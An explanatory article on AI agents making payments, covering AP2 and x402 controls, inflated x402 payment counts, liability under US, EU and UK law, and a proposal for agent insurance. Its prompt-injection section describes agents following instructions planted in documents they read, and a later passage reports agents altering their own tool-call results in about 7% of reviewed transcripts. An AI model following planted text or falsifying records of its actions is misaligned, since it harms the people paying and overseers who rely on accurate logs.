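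But suppose Harrow Mills asks an agent to order 5,000 copies of its annual report from an approved printer for no more than $3,000, and the agent orders last year's report for $2,500. Unless the mandate specified the edition, the payment goes through, because the printer is approved, the price is within budget and every signature is valid. Someone at Harrow Mills who saw the final order might notice the wrong year, though the evidence from Citigroup suggests that human review doesn't reliably catch such errors.

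### What x402 and agent wallets check

Coinbase's x402 protocol suits very small purchases, such as a single request for data. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, explain how it works:

1. An agent requests a paid resource from a website.
2. The site replies with payment terms and the code 402, a long-unused web status that means "Payment Required".
3. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment, usually in the dollar stablecoin USDC.
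4. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

The token's smart contract then checks the signed payee, amount and time window, and that nobody has already used the authorisation, but it doesn't check the user's mandate. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what the user allowed and what the contract enforces the "authority gap". Before a card payment goes through, the issuer can compare the merchant, amount and expiry date with the permission it gave. A blockchain has no issuer, so another contract or company has to enforce the rest of the mandate. The gap matters in practice because 98.7% of the 26,653 authorisations in the paper's sample from Coinbase's Base network followed a route that let anyone holding the signed authorisation submit it, although the money could still go only to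 the signed payee.

Other products limit how much money the agent can reach. Money reports that Coinbase introduced wallets in February that give agents "autonomous spending". The US broker Robinhood gives the agent a separate account. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that the agent can trade only with the money the customer puts in that account, although it can see the balances and transactions in all of the customer's accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, customer approval of each credit card charge is optional.

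| Control | What it checks | A mistake that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 with the user present | The user signed this order and payment | The user overlooked an error in the order |
| AP2 with the user absent | The order fits the signed constraints | The wrong item, within budget |
| x402 | Payee, amount, time window, single use | Buying the wrong data, or buying it 1,000 times |
| Separate account | The money is in that account | A bad trade with everything in it |

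### How much money agents move

x402 payments are numerous but tiny. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. The average was about 32 cents, so a thousandfold error in an average payment would cost roughly $320. They found another 49.5 million payments, worth $9 million, on Solana, using a looser definition.

Most of the payments on Base are poor evidence of agents buying things. Ling and colleagues classify 21% of them as fictitious, for example because the payer and payee were the same wallet. Another 64% were within groups of linked wallets. Some of those may be a platform's ordinary bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of independent customers. Facilitators pay the network fees, so inflating the count costs the person doing it almost nothing. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators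 about $356,000.

Payments that were not provably manufactured totalled at most $20.3 million, and Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service in the main public catalogue. There is therefore still very little experience of agents paying independent sellers without supervision, at least through x402. Errors have cost little so far, but that may change if agents start paying larger bills.

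### When an agent treats text as an instruction

Pash at first suspected a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. He found no sign of one. Treasure David had openly asked for money, and Pash had left the agent free to give it away.

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can confuse the two. Words in a web page, invoice or press release might therefore change what the agent does. This applies to models without wallets too. Text planted in a Harrow Mills announcement couldn't make an extraction model transfer money directly, but it might change the ratio in the record that payment software uses.

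AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker, which seems the right assumption. An agent that follows planted text still can't exceed a signed budget or pay someone outside an approved list, if the software checking those limits doesn't take instructions from the same text. The agent could, however, buy the wrong thing from an approved seller.

### Who bears the loss

Pash had no bank to ask for a refund. Customers whose agents pay from an ordinary account have more protection, but most of it covers payments the customer didn't authorise, and an agent's mistake often doesn't count as one.

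In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. But if a customer gives someone else the means to pay and that person exceeds the customer's instructions, the customer is generally liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulators had relatives and co-workers in mind, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether software counts as a person under this rule. The answer may not help the customer much, because if an agent counts as a person, the customer gave it access, and if it's only a tool, a bank can argue that the customer made the payment.

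Business transfers usually fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's own if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. But if they also agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the customer followed it but the bank didn't, the customer may not have to pay an excess that the procedure would have caught. A custodian that lets an agent send payments therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to agree on limits with its bank.

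Under EU and UK law, a payment provider normally has to refund a payment the customer didn't consent to, but not one it carried out as the customer instructed. It is less clear whether signing constraints in advance amounts to consent to every payment the agent makes within them. A bank would compare it to a standing instruction. Harrow Mills could reply that it never agreed to buy last year's report. The bank seems to have the better argument while the agent stays within the signed limits, and the customer does once the agent exceeds them.

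AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* raises the same question of who is accountable for an incorrect transaction, but doesn't assign the loss. The protocol provides signed evidence that payment networks can use in setting their own rules, and leaves dispute resolution out of scope. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, is now taking over the protocol's standardisation.

Contracts usually favour the companies. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the terms of five US platforms that offer trading agents (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. US brokerage insurance replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, so it doesn't cover money an agent loses at a solvent one. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026)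 notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 capped the developers' liability, with some exceptions, at twelve months of fees, which would be $2,400 for a firm paying $200 a month.

Hua and colleagues propose that companies offering agents deposit money to back specific promises, such as that an agent will never pay more than a set amount or pay anyone outside an approved list. Software would record the agent's actions in a signed log. If a customer reported a broken promise and an independent verifier confirmed it from the log, a smart contract would pay fixed compensation. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because agents sometimes falsify records. Hua and colleagues cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which investigated a breach of the Hugging Face platform and found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the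 transcripts reviewed.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when agents recorded approvals and actions as structured data. The false-positive rate was around 7% either way. Under a promise not to send more than $1,000, the violation in the LOBSTAR transfer would have been easy to prove, because the verifier wouldn't need to know what the agent had intended. Harrow Mills would get nothing for its 5,000 copies of the wrong report, since the agent kept every promise about amounts and payees.
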